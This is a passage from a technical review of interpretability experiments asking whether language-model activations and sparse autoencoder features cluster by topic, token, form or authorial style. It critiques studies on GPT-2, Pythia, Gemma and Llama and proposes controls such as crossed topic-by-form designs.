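Here $R$ is the rotation, $h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in block $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour in that block. If a block encodes only the current token, every occurrence of "a" has a close match. If it mixes token and topic, a close match must be the same token in a text on the same topic, which is rarer. Distances are therefore smaller when each block encodes one kind of information. The blocks start with 32 dimensions, and the method merges any two that share too much information.

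To interpret the subspaces, Huang and Hahn searched about 1.2 million activations for those pointing in nearly the same direction within a given subspace. For the word "a" in the phrase "under a different licence", at layer 4, the closest matches were other occurrences of "a" in one subspace, tokens that followed "under" in another, tokens at about the same position (around 118) in a third, and tokens from passages about licences and permission in a fourth. Depending on the subspace, a researcher could therefore take the same activation as evidence of grouping by token or by topic.

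Across the whole layer, Huang and Hahn interpreted the 11 subspaces as follows:

| Information | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Current token and its immediate context | 512 |
| Previous token | 64 |
| Repetition in the text | 64 |
| Position | 32 |
| Topic or main subject | 32 |
| No clear interpretation | 64 |

At layer 9, the topic subspace had grown to 64 dimensions, and the subspaces for local context covered longer stretches, such as a clause.

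These numbers matter for clustering because the subspaces are at right angles, so their squared distances add up to the squared distance between whole activations:

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = \sum_s \lVert x^{(s)} - y^{(s)} \rVert^2$$

If every dimension varied equally, the current token and its immediate context would account for two thirds of the squared distance between activations at layer 4, and topic for about 4%. Clusters of whole activations would then mostly reflect local wording, even if the activations contained a clean topic subspace.

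Some dimensions vary much more than others. In one of the uninterpreted subspaces, nearly all activations pointed the same way. In the examples shown, their lengths were between 10 and 50, except at the end-of-sequence marker, where the length was about 2,000. If only some texts in an experiment ended with that marker, this difference in length alone would split the last-token activations into two groups.

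The boundary between token and category was not sharp either. One subspace grouped an occurrence of "John" with other first names, while another grouped it only with other occurrences of "John". A third subspace usually grouped activations by current token, but it put different tokens together when they were fairly uncommon and had already occurred in the text.

The topic interpretation needs more testing. Passages about licences share words such as "licence" and "permission", so the topic subspace may summarise recent vocabulary. Huang and Hahn had stronger evidence for the previous-token subspace. They replaced each subspace's activations with those from a text with a different previous token and measured the effect on GPT-2's choice between two names. Replacing the previous-token subspace had an effect of 3.60, and the next largest effect was 0.03. None of their five tests of this kind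 concerned topic.

### Susceptibility clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M by clustering susceptibilities rather than activations. Susceptibilities estimate how each attention head would respond if a particular token $y$ occurred slightly more often after a particular context $x$ in the training data.

To estimate them, the team sampled many slightly altered versions of the model's weights. For each version, they measured the prediction error on $y$ after $x$, written $\ell_{xy}$, and a quantity $\phi_C$ that depends on attention head $C$. The susceptibility is

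$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big]$$

where $L$ is the average error over all text. Each context–token pair therefore has one number per attention head.

An activation at the end of context $x$ depends only on $x$. If a context can continue with ten different tokens, it has one activation but ten susceptibility vectors. The token labels on susceptibility clusters refer to the token the model is predicting, whereas those on activation clusters usually refer to the token it has just read.

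Gordon and colleagues computed vectors for 780,000 pairs, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, and connected each pair to its nearest neighbours. They then looked for clusters of pairs with many connections to each other and few to pairs outside the cluster. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described over 90% of the pairs.

The same token often fell into different clusters according to its function. An asterisk was in one cluster when it meant multiplication and in another when it marked emphasis. The token "00" also had separate clusters for minutes in a time and values in computer code. Clusters also grouped different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

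Token identity therefore cannot explain all of these clusters, but other surface features might. The letters "h", "u", "y", "o" and "w" formed a cluster when used as variable names after a multiplication sign, so the sign may explain the cluster. The two kinds of asterisk occur in different types of document, with different symbols around them. The cluster of "will" and "must" is better evidence of a grammatical category because the preceding words vary, though these verbs also tend to occur in similar contexts.

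Some indirect evidence suggests that activations contain similar groups. In sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M's activations, Gordon and colleagues found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters. A feature counted as a match if it responded unusually strongly to the cluster's tokens and weakly to those of a random selection of other clusters. But a feature that detects every opening bracket could pass this test for a cluster of brackets in function calls, so a match doesn't show that activations separate tokens by function as the clusters do.

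The clusters also persisted in larger Pythia models. When the team used susceptibilities from models of 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the pairs in each cluster stayed closer together than random sets of pairs. This is better evidence about size than the comparison of Gemma and Llama, because all the models belong to one family. But when the team clustered the pairs from scratch using the larger models' susceptibilities, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest that the larger models may respond to more patterns, or that the estimates may be noisier.

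### Vocabulary as confound or carrier

All these results leave topic hard to separate from vocabulary. A language model receives only tokens, so topic can affect its activations only through them. If football reports cluster because they contain "league" and "goalkeeper", the cluster may still reflect topic, because writers convey the topic through such words.

Topic affects a model's activations through vocabulary. A researcher who removes every difference in vocabulary between football reports and recipes also removes the difference in topic, and would learn little about the model from the loss of the clusters. If the objection that a topic cluster is "only vocabulary" covers every word, it would therefore apply to any topic cluster, even in a model that encodes meaning.

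The objection is stronger when words differ for reasons unrelated to topic. If all the football reports come from one newspaper, which prints its name in each report and uses British spelling, the reports could cluster by source. Researchers can remove such words without removing the topic, or add football reports from a blog and check whether they join the same cluster.

A topic cluster that TF-IDF reproduces can still be genuine, but it isn't evidence that the model does more than preserve its input. A stricter test would check whether the cluster depends on particular words. Researchers could split the football texts into one set that uses "league" and "goalkeeper" and another that uses "striker" and "penalty", with no topic words in common. If both sets cluster together and apart from the recipes, and they don't share a source or format, exact word matches are a poor explanation. The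 trained word vectors may still explain the cluster, since "goalkeeper" and "striker" could have similar vectors before the first layer. The control with trained embeddings and random layers would test this.

### Fixed words or fixed meaning

Experiments can separate words from meaning by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The table compares four sentences with "The dog bit the man".

| Sentence | Words | Meaning |
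|---|---|---|
| "The man bit the dog" | Same | Different |
| "The man was bitten by the dog" | Mostly the same | Same |
| "A hound sank its teeth into some guy" | Different | Nearly the same |
| "Interest rates rose" | Different | Different |

The first sentence allows a clean test because it contains exactly the same words as the original, which makes GPT-2's averaged activations identical before the first layer. Any later difference must come from how the model handles word order. That difference could reflect grammar or position rather than who bit whom. The second sentence changes the form but not the event, so if reversing the roles moves the activation further than rewriting the sentence in the passive, a change of form is a less likely explanation. Last-token pooling would need a common closing token because one of these sentences ends in "man" and another in "dog". Shuffling all the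 words is a cruder version of the same test, since the result usually has no clear meaning.

Houghton and colleagues applied the same principle to single words. Besides nouns and verbs, they studied 49 nouns that occur both as the subject and as the object of a sentence. The part of the activation specific to a word in one role was close to zero at the lowest layer, as it should be when the same token has the same starting vector, and it grew with depth. In the deepest layer, the kind of probe they used for nouns and verbs distinguished subjects from objects with 80% accuracy in the largest OPT-BabyLM model and 84% in the largest Pythia model. The preceding words may have helped here too, since an object usually follows a verb.

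Keeping the words fixed can therefore show that activations contain more than vocabulary, but not that this extra information determines the clusters. The word itself accounted for far more of the variation than whether it was a noun or a verb, or a subject or an object.

Changing the words while keeping the meaning fixed tests the clusters more directly. If "The dog bit the man" is closer to a paraphrase about a hound than to unrelated sentences of similar length and form, shared content words cannot be the reason. But "dog" and "hound" may have similar vectors, so the two sentences could be close even if the model doesn't combine their words into an event. The same problem arises with `2 + 2` and `two plus two`, because "2" and "two" occur in similar contexts. Real paraphrases also often keep names and numbers, so some vocabulary still overlaps.

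The hardest test compares the two kinds of change directly. If the hound sentence is closer to "The dog bit the man" than "The man bit the dog" is, meaning outweighs shared words for those sentences. Averaging the activations strongly favours shared words at the start, because the distance between the two sentences with the same words is zero before the first layer. A model could represent who bit whom accurately and still fail this test if that information has little effect on distance.

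## Topic against surface form in matched sentences

A set of matched sentences expresses one idea in several forms, such as `8-3` and "Eight minus three". If activations encode meaning, they should be similar across the forms of one idea. In 2026, a researcher ran 241 such sets (688 short texts) through GPT-2 Small and read the activations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The most selective SAE features differed between forms of the same topic, but the complete feature vectors were more alike within topics than between them. A follow-up found both patterns in Google's Gemma 2 9B.

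### The texts and the features

The texts fall into seven categories, which the researcher treated as topics:

| Category | Forms | One idea in two of the forms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mathematics | Symbolic, verbal, prose | `8-3` / "Eight minus three" |
| Complex mathematics | Symbolic, verbal, prose | `d/dx(x²) = 2x` / "The derivative of x squared equals two x" |
| Python | Code, pseudocode | `if x > 0: return True` / "If x is greater than zero then return true" |
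| Non-English | Spanish, French, German | "Gracias" / "Merci" |
| Social | Full, partial, standard | "this slaps fr fr" / "This is really good" |
| Formal | High, moderate, plain | "The results show a significant correlation" / "The results show a real connection" |
| Conversational | First person, third person, neutral | "I'm planning a trip to Japan" / "There are plans for a trip to Japan" |

Each text became one vector of 24,576 feature values. *A black box made less opaque part 1* explains in its account of the pilot study that the SAE encoded every token separately and the researcher then averaged the results. Averaging the activations before encoding them had hidden some category-specific features, because the encoder is nonlinear and an average activation doesn't correspond to any real token.

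To find selective features, or "specialists", the researcher scored each feature on every combination of category and form. The score is the number of texts in that combination on which the feature reaches a value of at least 5, minus the number of texts in other categories on which it does. Texts in other forms of the same category aren't subtracted, so a feature that responded to all arithmetic, in digits or in words, could score well for every form of simple mathematics.

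For each pair of forms, the researcher then compared the two lists of five best specialists using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share one feature have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11.

### Do selective features follow form?

In GPT-2 Small, the average overlap between forms of the same category was 0.13 in the first write-up and 0.15 in the follow-up, which used the same texts. In 6 of the 19 pairs of forms, the two lists of specialist features had nothing in common. Gemma's average was 0.18. For simple mathematics in GPT-2, one feature was the top specialist for symbolic texts, and another was the top specialist for both verbal and prose texts. The researcher concluded that specialists detect form rather than meaning.

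The pilot study supports this more directly. *A peek inside the black box part 1*, an earlier write-up of the pilot, examined which tokens activated each specialist in a set of 70 texts. The mathematics specialist responded mainly to operators such as "+", "=" and "^", and the Python specialist to closing parentheses followed by a colon. Most of the pilot's specialists barely responded when the researcher applied them to the matched sentences. The main exceptions were in categories with distinctive symbols, such as emojis and mathematical notation.

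The overlap figures are weaker evidence, because the researcher compared them with a perfect score of 1, and even features that ignore form could score far below that. Suppose a topic has 20 features that respond equally well to all its forms, and small differences between texts decide which five rank highest. Two such lists of five would have an expected overlap of 0.155, almost exactly the figure in the follow-up. Two random lists of five from 24,576 features would almost never share one. Neither write-up reports overlaps between different categories, which would be a useful baseline.

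Low overlap between forms also doesn't show that a feature follows form. To show that, the feature would have to respond to the same form in another topic. Only the two mathematics categories share their forms, so most of the data can't be used to test this.

The scoring rule favours features of whole categories over features of individual ideas. Each combination of category and form has about 34 texts. A specialist for symbolic arithmetic has to respond to most of those in its combination, including `8-3`, `5x3` and `3^2`, which share digits and notation but have different meanings. A feature that responded only to "eight minus three", in every form, would score only 1 and never appear on the list.

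Rewording a text may also turn off some selective features for reasons unrelated to what they detect. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and checked which features stayed active when they paraphrased a text. Features active on at least half of the inputs stayed active 96 to nearly 100% of the time, while those active on 0.5 to 5% of the inputs did so only 59 to 65% of the time.

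These SAEs keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. A rare feature close to the cutoff can drop out after a small change in its score or a competitor's. Of the features nearest the cutoff, 94% disappeared under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of features kept from 32 to 128, average survival of rare features fell from 65% to 50%, while dictionary size made little difference. This explanation may not apply to other types of SAE. Some rare features may also detect wording, and those should disappear when the wording changes.

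### Rare features that match meaning

Evidence from Gemma conflicts with the idea that selective features mostly detect form. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE features from Gemma 2 9B to find the same item in different notations. They encoded each token, averaged the results, and weighted each feature by its rarity, as TF-IDF does with words, so features active on every item had no effect.

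The table shows how highly the correct match ranked among the candidates in three of their tasks. The score is the average of 1 divided by the correct match's rank, so it would be 1 if the match always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. Lean, HOL Light and Metamath are formal languages for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

| Task | Best text-only baseline | Raw activations | SAE features | SAE features weighted by rarity |
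|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Lean to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Chinese terms to English terms | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.754 |

Weighting features by rarity greatly improved all three scores. For a Chinese term meaning "fee", the correct English match ranked 40th with unweighted features. A feature labelled "mathematical or programming notation", which is active on 99% of tokens in the Pile, contributed the most to their similarity. After weighting, a feature for fees and payments contributed 88% of the similarity, and the correct match ranked first.

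Meaning doesn't explain every match. About half of the weighted similarity between formal mathematical statements came from notation features, and the advantage over word and character counts was small for Metamath. But shared wording can't easily explain the result for Chinese, because the two scripts share almost no strings. Rare features can therefore identify the same concept in different forms, at least in a model of this size. The matched-sentence experiment would have missed such features if they were specific to individual ideas.

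### Whole vectors group by category

Across all 24,576 features in GPT-2 Small, texts in the same category but different forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for texts in different categories. A permutation test gave p < 0.0001.

The follow-up reports different figures in its summary and main text. The summary gives 0.503 and 0.137 for GPT-2, and 0.825 and 0.695 for Gemma. The main text gives 0.53 and 0.14 for GPT-2, and 0.93 and 0.80 for Gemma. In both sets, the first figure is higher than the second for each model, and the gap for Gemma is 0.13.

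Whole vectors can group by topic even if the most active features differ between forms. In the pilot, the five most active features accounted for only about 3 to 10% of a text's total activation. For example, a text with a total activation of 100 might have five features at 2 each and another 245 sharing the remaining 90 equally. A second text with the same values for those 245 features, but five different features at 2 each, would have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the first. Specialists can contribute even less, because the researcher chose them for selectivity and they may not be among the most active features.

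The researcher suggested that the model has specialized features that detect form and many weaker features that together encode meaning. The arithmetic shows only that the two findings are compatible. The weaker features could equally well respond to common words, punctuation and text length. In Gemma, Yang and colleagues found that features active on more than 1% of tokens accounted for 56 to 91% of the unweighted similarity between correctly matched items. Such features could also explain why texts in different categories had a similarity of at least 0.695 in the follow-up.

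The silhouette scores show a smaller advantage for category over form than the cosines do. The score for category was higher by 0.042 in GPT-2 and 0.080 in Gemma. This comparison is slightly biased against form because most forms occur in only one category. The nearest texts in another form are therefore usually in the same category, which lowers the silhouette score for form.

Suppose texts that share both category and form have an average squared distance of 100, and a difference in either one adds 10. If each category has three forms that no other category uses, the silhouette is 0.057 for category and 0.047 for form, even though category and form affect distance equally. The reported gaps between the two scores are larger than 0.01, so some of the category effect is probably real.

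The PCA results are weaker evidence of organisation by topic than the follow-up suggests, because PCA doesn't use the topic labels. The first two components accounted for 12.8% of the variance in GPT-2 and 52.5% in Gemma. The follow-up describes these figures as variance explained by topic and infers that Gemma is more strongly organised by topic, but the two components could reflect length, notation or features shared by nearly all texts.

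The results across Gemma's layers also fit poorly with a simple account based on meaning. Category clusters appeared in all four tested layers of GPT-2, from layer 6 to layer 11, but only in the last of Gemma's four tested layers. In DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, Acevedo and colleagues found that paraphrases were most similar in the middle layers and less similar in the last layer. Common features may have hidden topic clusters in Gemma's middle layers, since Yang's team matched concepts at layer 20 of 42 after weighting features by rarity.

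### Are the topics really topics?

Three of the seven categories, Formal, Social and Conversational, describe how a text is written rather than its topic. The Formal texts cover both laboratory work and law, and the Conversational ones cover both meetings and travel. A fourth category, Non-English, is defined by language. Its greetings and thanks would belong with Conversational if the categories followed meaning. A cluster of Spanish, French and German greetings is better evidence of grouping by language than by topic.

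The labels are harder to interpret when the forms vary. "We saw this happen in the lab" is labeled Formal because it is the plain version of a formal sentence. If it lies close to the other Formal texts, shared content explains this better than shared formality, but shared words such as "lab" and "results" could also be the cause.

A style can also be more than a set of surface features. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) identified SAE features, shared by English, Hebrew and Russian, that represent informal language. Changing the strength of these features made generated text more or less formal in those three languages and in six others not used to find them. A Social cluster might therefore reflect an abstract representation of informality rather than a topic or a list of slang words.

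Many of the matched texts share much of their wording. "I think the meeting went pretty well today" and "She thinks the meeting went pretty well today" share six of their ten distinct words. Python code and its pseudocode share variable names and words such as "return". Symbolic and verbal arithmetic are exceptions, since `8-3` and "Eight minus three" share no text.

The categories also differ from each other much more than most of the forms do. Some Social texts differ from their partial versions by only an emoji, and Conversational texts by a pronoun and a verb ending, while the categories range from French to Python. Any similarity measure that responds to wording would be higher within categories than between them. The values of 0.50 and 0.14 therefore partly reflect the researcher's choice of categories and forms.

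The texts also vary in length. `8-3` has three characters, while one prose version of a trigonometric identity has 17 words. During the pilot, the researcher began excluding padding tokens, which bring short texts up to a uniform length, from the average. This corrected one length effect, but the first token still accounts for a much larger share of the average in a short text than in a long one.

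The comparison between models doesn't resolve these problems. The follow-up ranked pairs of category–form combinations by similarity in GPT-2 and in Gemma, and the two rankings largely matched. Rankings of the combinations by how many features they activated also matched, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Both models processed the same texts, so shared words and lengths could produce these matches just as meaning could.

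The permutation test, the main statistical control, shows that the category labels are associated with the feature vectors, but it can't separate topic from style, vocabulary or length. The second model and the silhouette comparison between category and form are useful, but neither holds wording or length constant. The write-ups report no text-only baseline and no comparison with random weights.

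The average of 0.50 also combines all texts in a category, so it doesn't show whether `8-3` is closer to its match, "Eight minus three", than to "Five times three". That comparison would test whether the vectors preserve the idea itself, and the researcher could run it on the existing texts.

### Feature vectors are not activations

All these results describe SAE features, which can group texts differently from the activations themselves. An SAE reconstructs an activation by adding up directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a feature value $f_i$. Leaving aside a constant, the dot product of two reconstructed activations is

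$$\sum_i \sum_j f_i\, f'_j\, (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The dot product of the two feature vectors, $\sum_i f_i f'_i$, ignores any similarity between different feature directions. Suppose one feature responds to the symbol "+" and another to the word "plus", and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If one text activates only the first feature and another text activates only the second, their feature vectors have a similarity of 0, but their reconstructed activations have a similarity of 0.8. The SAE could therefore make two forms look unrelated when the model represents them similarly.

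The SAE can also make categories look more distinct. It removes weak signals, and its values are never negative, so texts with few active features in common have a cosine similarity close to zero. Raw GPT-2 activations usually have high cosine similarity even for unrelated texts. Running the same analysis on the raw activations would show how much the SAE contributes.

### Controversial subjects in GPT-2

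A small study of GPT-2 used a stricter format to test whether the model represents political controversy differently from other kinds. The researcher wrote 20 prompts of the form "[Thing] is", such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is", and took the activation at the last token. There were five prompts in each of four groups: politically controversial, morally controversial, neutral and abstract, and neutral and concrete.

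The original activations were too similar for cosine similarity to be useful. After the researcher subtracted the average activation, groups appeared in the last layer. The main division was between abstract or social subjects and concrete, physical ones, rather than controversial and neutral ones. The model's next-token predictions did not clearly differ between the groups.

Every prompt ends in "is", so the last word can't explain the division, but the format might. The researcher suggested that "[Thing] is" resembles the opening of an encyclopedia article. Such articles usually begin by classifying their subject, so the prompt may emphasise what kind of thing the subject is. The prompt "People are angry about [thing] because" might bring out controversy instead. If the main axis changed with the wording around the same 20 subjects, it would reflect the prompts as much as the subjects.

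With only five prompts per group, a few unusual words could also create the pattern. Political and moral controversies tend to involve abstract or social subjects, so the five neutral abstract prompts are almost the only evidence that can separate abstraction from controversy. Most prompts had three to five tokens, so the position of "is" varied. Abstract nouns often share endings such as "-ism", and attention could carry that information to the last token. The researcher identified the axis only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new prompts.

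### A fully crossed design

A better experiment would cross topic with form, so that every topic occurs in every form. Football, cooking and banking could each appear as a news report, a list, a dialogue and a set of instructions. Each activation then divides into

$$x_{tfr} = \mu + \alpha_t + \beta_f + \gamma_{tf} + \varepsilon_{tfr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_t$ is the effect of topic $t$, $\beta_f$ is the effect of form $f$, and $\gamma_{tf}$ is the effect specific to that combination. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{tfr}$, is what distinguishes text $r$ from others with the same topic and form. If every combination has the same number of texts, the variances of these parts add up to the total variance, so researchers can compare the shares due to topic and form.

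A dataset of six topics, with ten ideas per topic and each idea written in four forms, has 240 texts. Even meaningless topic labels would account for some of the variance in their activations. The expected share is 5/239, or 2.1%, if the activations are unrelated, but 5/59, or 8.5%, if the four versions of each idea have identical activations. A permutation test should therefore keep all versions of an idea together when it shuffles the topic labels.

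Length is the easier variable to match. Researchers can write all texts to the same number of tokens, or at least give every combination the same range of lengths. Word overlap requires more planning, because topics differ in vocabulary by nature. One solution is to give each topic two sets of content words and use each set for half of its ideas. Researchers could then compare these pairs:

| Topic | Form | Content words | What the pair measures |
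|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | None shared | Topic without repeated words |
| Different | Same | None shared | Form |
| Same | Different | Some shared | Topic with repeated words |
| Different | Different | None shared | Baseline |

If texts on the same topic have closer activations than texts in the same form, even without shared content words, topic outweighs form for those texts. Function words also need checking, since two lists may both rarely use "the". Choosing pairs with equal overall word overlap would make the comparison fairer. The design still needs the control with trained embeddings and random layers, to rule out that same-topic texts are closer only because their words have similar vectors.

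The result would still depend on which topics and forms the researchers chose. Football and banking will be further apart than football and rugby, and code will differ more from prose than one paragraph of prose differs from another. Testing several levels of difference in both topic and form would show whether topic outweighs only minor changes in form or major ones too.

Researchers have already used parts of this design. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) analysed models writing the same 20 programs in every programming language in its collection. In the middle layers, what a program did accounted for more of the variance than the language it was written in, while language mattered more in the earlier and later layers. In a control model, language mattered more in every layer.

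*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared SAE features for 300 sentences across languages, scripts and rewordings, with randomly paired sentences as a baseline. The main analysis used Gemma 3 27B, but the pattern held in the 1B version, so this kind of experiment is feasible on a small model.

Acevedo and colleagues tested grammar and meaning separately in DeepSeek-V3. They estimated a sentence's meaning by averaging the activations of its translations into six languages, then removed this component from the sentence's activations. The correct paraphrase was among the three nearest candidates 85% of the time before the removal and 66% afterwards, compared with 83% when they removed the component of an unrelated sentence. A classifier for grammatical patterns still had 85% accuracy after the meaning component was removed. Removing an estimate of grammar instead reduced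 the classifier's accuracy to 10%, while the paraphrase score rose to 90%. Grammar and meaning are therefore partly separable in a very large model, but the same test on GPT-2 Small could turn out differently.

The matched sentences from the GPT-2 experiment already include about 200 texts in which simple and complex mathematics each appear in symbolic, verbal and prose form. Researchers could use these to check whether activations for symbolic arithmetic are closer to those for verbal arithmetic or to those for symbolic calculus. They would first have to select texts of similar length, because the complex examples are usually much longer.

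## Author and genre style

A small model's activations on a short excerpt from a novel contain enough information to identify the book. It is less clear how much of that information is about the author's style, because every novel also has its own characters, setting and subject. There is much weaker evidence that excerpts cluster by author without a trained probe to separate them.

### Excerpts from thirteen books

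Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, cut novels into excerpts, typically 8 to 128 tokens long. Excerpts could begin and end anywhere, even inside a word. They ran the excerpts through Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model from Meta, and kept the last token's activation after every layer. All the excerpts in a comparison had the same number of tokens, so length can't explain the results.

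The main test compared George Eliot's *Silas Marner* with Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. After reducing the activations to 64 principal components, the team trained a linear probe on 70% of the excerpts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy exceeded 90% with long excerpts and deep layers, compared with 50% for guessing. It was much lower for very short excerpts and in the first few layers. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 3 1B, Qwen3 1.7B and SmolLM2 1.7B.

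Sarfati and colleagues emphasise that activations in deep layers encode authorship and those in early layers do not. But last-token pooling would produce this pattern for almost any property of a whole excerpt, because in the lowest layers the last token's activation mostly reflects that token alone. Averaging over all tokens might separate the two novels even in the earliest layers.

The team also trained a small neural network as a probe to identify which of 13 books by seven authors an excerpt came from. It was correct for about 75% of 128-token excerpts, compared with 8% for guessing. One of the books, George Sand's *Jacques*, was in French and therefore easy to recognise.

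### The author or the book?

The main argument for style is that the probe confused books by the same author more often than books by different authors:

| Author | Books | Confusion with the same author | Confusion with other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melville | *Moby Dick*, *Pierre* | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Twain | *Life on the Mississippi*, *Roughing It* | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Austen | *Emma*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Sense and Sensibility* | 37.5% | 1.5% |
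| Woolf | *Night and Day*, *The Voyage Out* | 44.8% | 2.1% |
| Hawthorne | *The House of the Seven Gables*, *The Scarlet Letter* | 45.6% | 3.3% |

The probe must therefore use something that an author's books have in common. If it detected only the author, it would have to guess between two books by the same person and would be wrong about half the time. The confusion rates for Woolf and Hawthorne are close to half, but Melville's is far lower, even though he published his two novels only a year apart.

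Subject matter may explain much of the difference. Austen's three novels are all about courtship among the English gentry, and both of Hawthorne's take place in New England. Melville's *Moby Dick* is about a whaling voyage, while *Pierre* is a family drama on land. Woolf's novels are better evidence for style, since *Night and Day* takes place in London and much of *The Voyage Out* in South America, though both follow young English people of a similar class as they fall in love.

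A stricter test would train the probe on some of an author's books and test it on another. Hicke and Mimno (2025) split 81 novels by 27 authors this way in *Looking for the Inner Music*, but they fine-tuned whole models instead of training probes on fixed activations. They used Flan-T5, a family of Google models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B for comparison. Each test item was one sentence of 20 to 50 words.

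The largest Flan-T5 and Llama 3 8B each identified the author of more than half of the test sentences. On novels excluded from training, their accuracy was about 6.5 times chance, or roughly 24%. Some of what the models learned about an author therefore carried over to a new book, but much of it was specific to the novels in training. In the experiment with 13 books, training and test excerpts came from the same novels, so the 75% result reflects both kinds of information.

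### Names and memorised passages

Character names are an obvious clue to which book an excerpt comes from. Suppose a probe recognises only words that occur in a single book, such as names of people and places, and guesses when an excerpt contains none. It would score 90% on two novels if 80% of the excerpts contained such a word, and 75% on 13 books if about 73% did. Neither 80% nor 73% is implausible for excerpts of around 100 words. Sarfati and colleagues did not mask names or run a text-only baseline, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from names.

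When Hicke and Mimno masked proper nouns in the unseen novels, accuracy fell by an average of 4% for the largest Flan-T5 and 9% for Llama 3 8B. The drops are modest, but an unseen novel mostly has unfamiliar names, so masking them removes little the model could use. Names probably matter more in novels the model has trained on. The tokens with the most distinctive attention for each author included "Rochester" for Charlotte Brontë, "Holmes" for Arthur Conan Doyle and "Ralph" for Woolf. Ralph is a main character in *Night and Day*, one of the 13 books in the probe experiment.

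The models may also have memorised famous novels. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B could already name the author of 33% of the excerpts in the authorship collection and 88% of the Dickens excerpts. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 could name the author of only one excerpt, so memorisation can't explain its results. Sarfati and colleagues asked their models to continue passages from the novels and found no substantial memorisation. This is evidence against memorisation in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, although a model could associate a passage with its author without being able to recite what follows.

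### Shuffled words

To test whether the probes relied on syntax, Sarfati and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each excerpt and trained new probes on the result. The new probes distinguished Eliot from Woolf with 97% accuracy when every token was shuffled separately, and with 95% and 92% accuracy when blocks of 4 and 32 tokens stayed together. The model's activations for shuffled text were therefore enough to identify the novel. Shuffling preserves vocabulary, punctuation and names, so any of these could explain the probes' accuracy.

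This control doesn't show that the original probes ignored word order, because new probes were trained on the shuffled text. Hicke and Mimno instead fine-tuned models on normal sentences and tested them on shuffled ones. The accuracy of the largest Flan-T5 fell below that of a classifier that used only TF-IDF word counts. The model may have relied on word order, or the shuffled sentences may have been too unlike its training data. Either way, the two results are compatible, because the words alone can identify an author even if a model trained on intact sentences also uses their order.

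Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, measured the contribution of different kinds of words. They trained one small GPT-2 model from scratch for each of eight authors, using about 643,000 tokens per author. Each model has eight layers, 128 dimensions and roughly 8 million parameters. They then assigned each held-out book to the author whose model predicted it best, and all the assignments were correct.

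They repeated this after replacing some of the words. Models trained only on content words reliably learned the patterns of six of the eight authors. Models trained only on function words, such as "the" and "of", did so for five, and models trained only on parts of speech did so for three. Grammar alone therefore distinguished these authors less well than vocabulary did. But content words reflect names and subject matter as well as an author's preferences, and the difference between content and function words was not statistically significant.

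The best evidence for style comes from the *Oz* books, a series that L. Frank Baum began and Ruth Plumly Thompson continued. Their books share a fictional world and many characters, yet Stropkay and colleagues could tell the two authors apart using prediction errors from models trained on each author's *Oz* books. The Baum model also predicted a Baum book from outside the series better than the Thompson model did, which familiar names don't explain well. However, prediction errors don't show how either author's texts are arranged in activation space.

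### Translations and artificial authors

Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* from Hugo's *Ninety-Three* in French, where it scored 79%. It scored 82% on the English translations without retraining, which suggests that it did not depend on the novelists' exact words. But it scored only 63 to 65% on pairs that included Zola's *Germinal*, so it had learned something fairly specific to the original pair.

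This rules out French spelling and most French vocabulary as explanations, but it isn't evidence for style over content. A translation replaces nearly all the author's words but keeps the story. Emma Bovary is still called Emma, and *Ninety-Three* is still about civil war in revolutionary France. Some aspects of style, such as sentence length, survive too. Names are a simpler explanation because they largely survive both translation and shuffling.

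The team also computed the direction from one author's average activation to another's in French and in English, and compared the two. Their cosine similarity was 0.4 to 0.5, whereas that of random vectors in 2,048 dimensions is usually within about 0.02 of 0. Random vectors are too weak a baseline, since activations vary mostly along a few shared directions. A better baseline would be the similarity between the French direction for Flaubert and Hugo and the English direction for a different pair of authors.

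Another control used language models as authors. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each wrote fiction in a nineteenth-century style on the same six topics: guilt, infidelity, sailing, the countryside, marriage and solitude. Linear probes on Llama 3.2 1B's activations distinguished GPT-4o's texts from GPT-4.1's with high accuracy. Llama could not have memorised the new texts, and both GPT models wrote on every topic.

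This is stronger evidence for style than the comparison of Eliot and Woolf, whose novels differ in period as well as subject. But two stories about sailing can still have different captains, ships and plots, and excerpts from one story could appear in both the training and test sets. Training the probe on five topics and testing it on the sixth would reduce this problem. Having both models rewrite the same story with the same names would reduce it further.

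### When content predicts the style label

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much a style classifier can depend on content. They used English translations of the Bible, which express the same passages in different styles, and varied how many passages the translations shared. Their measure of overlap is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

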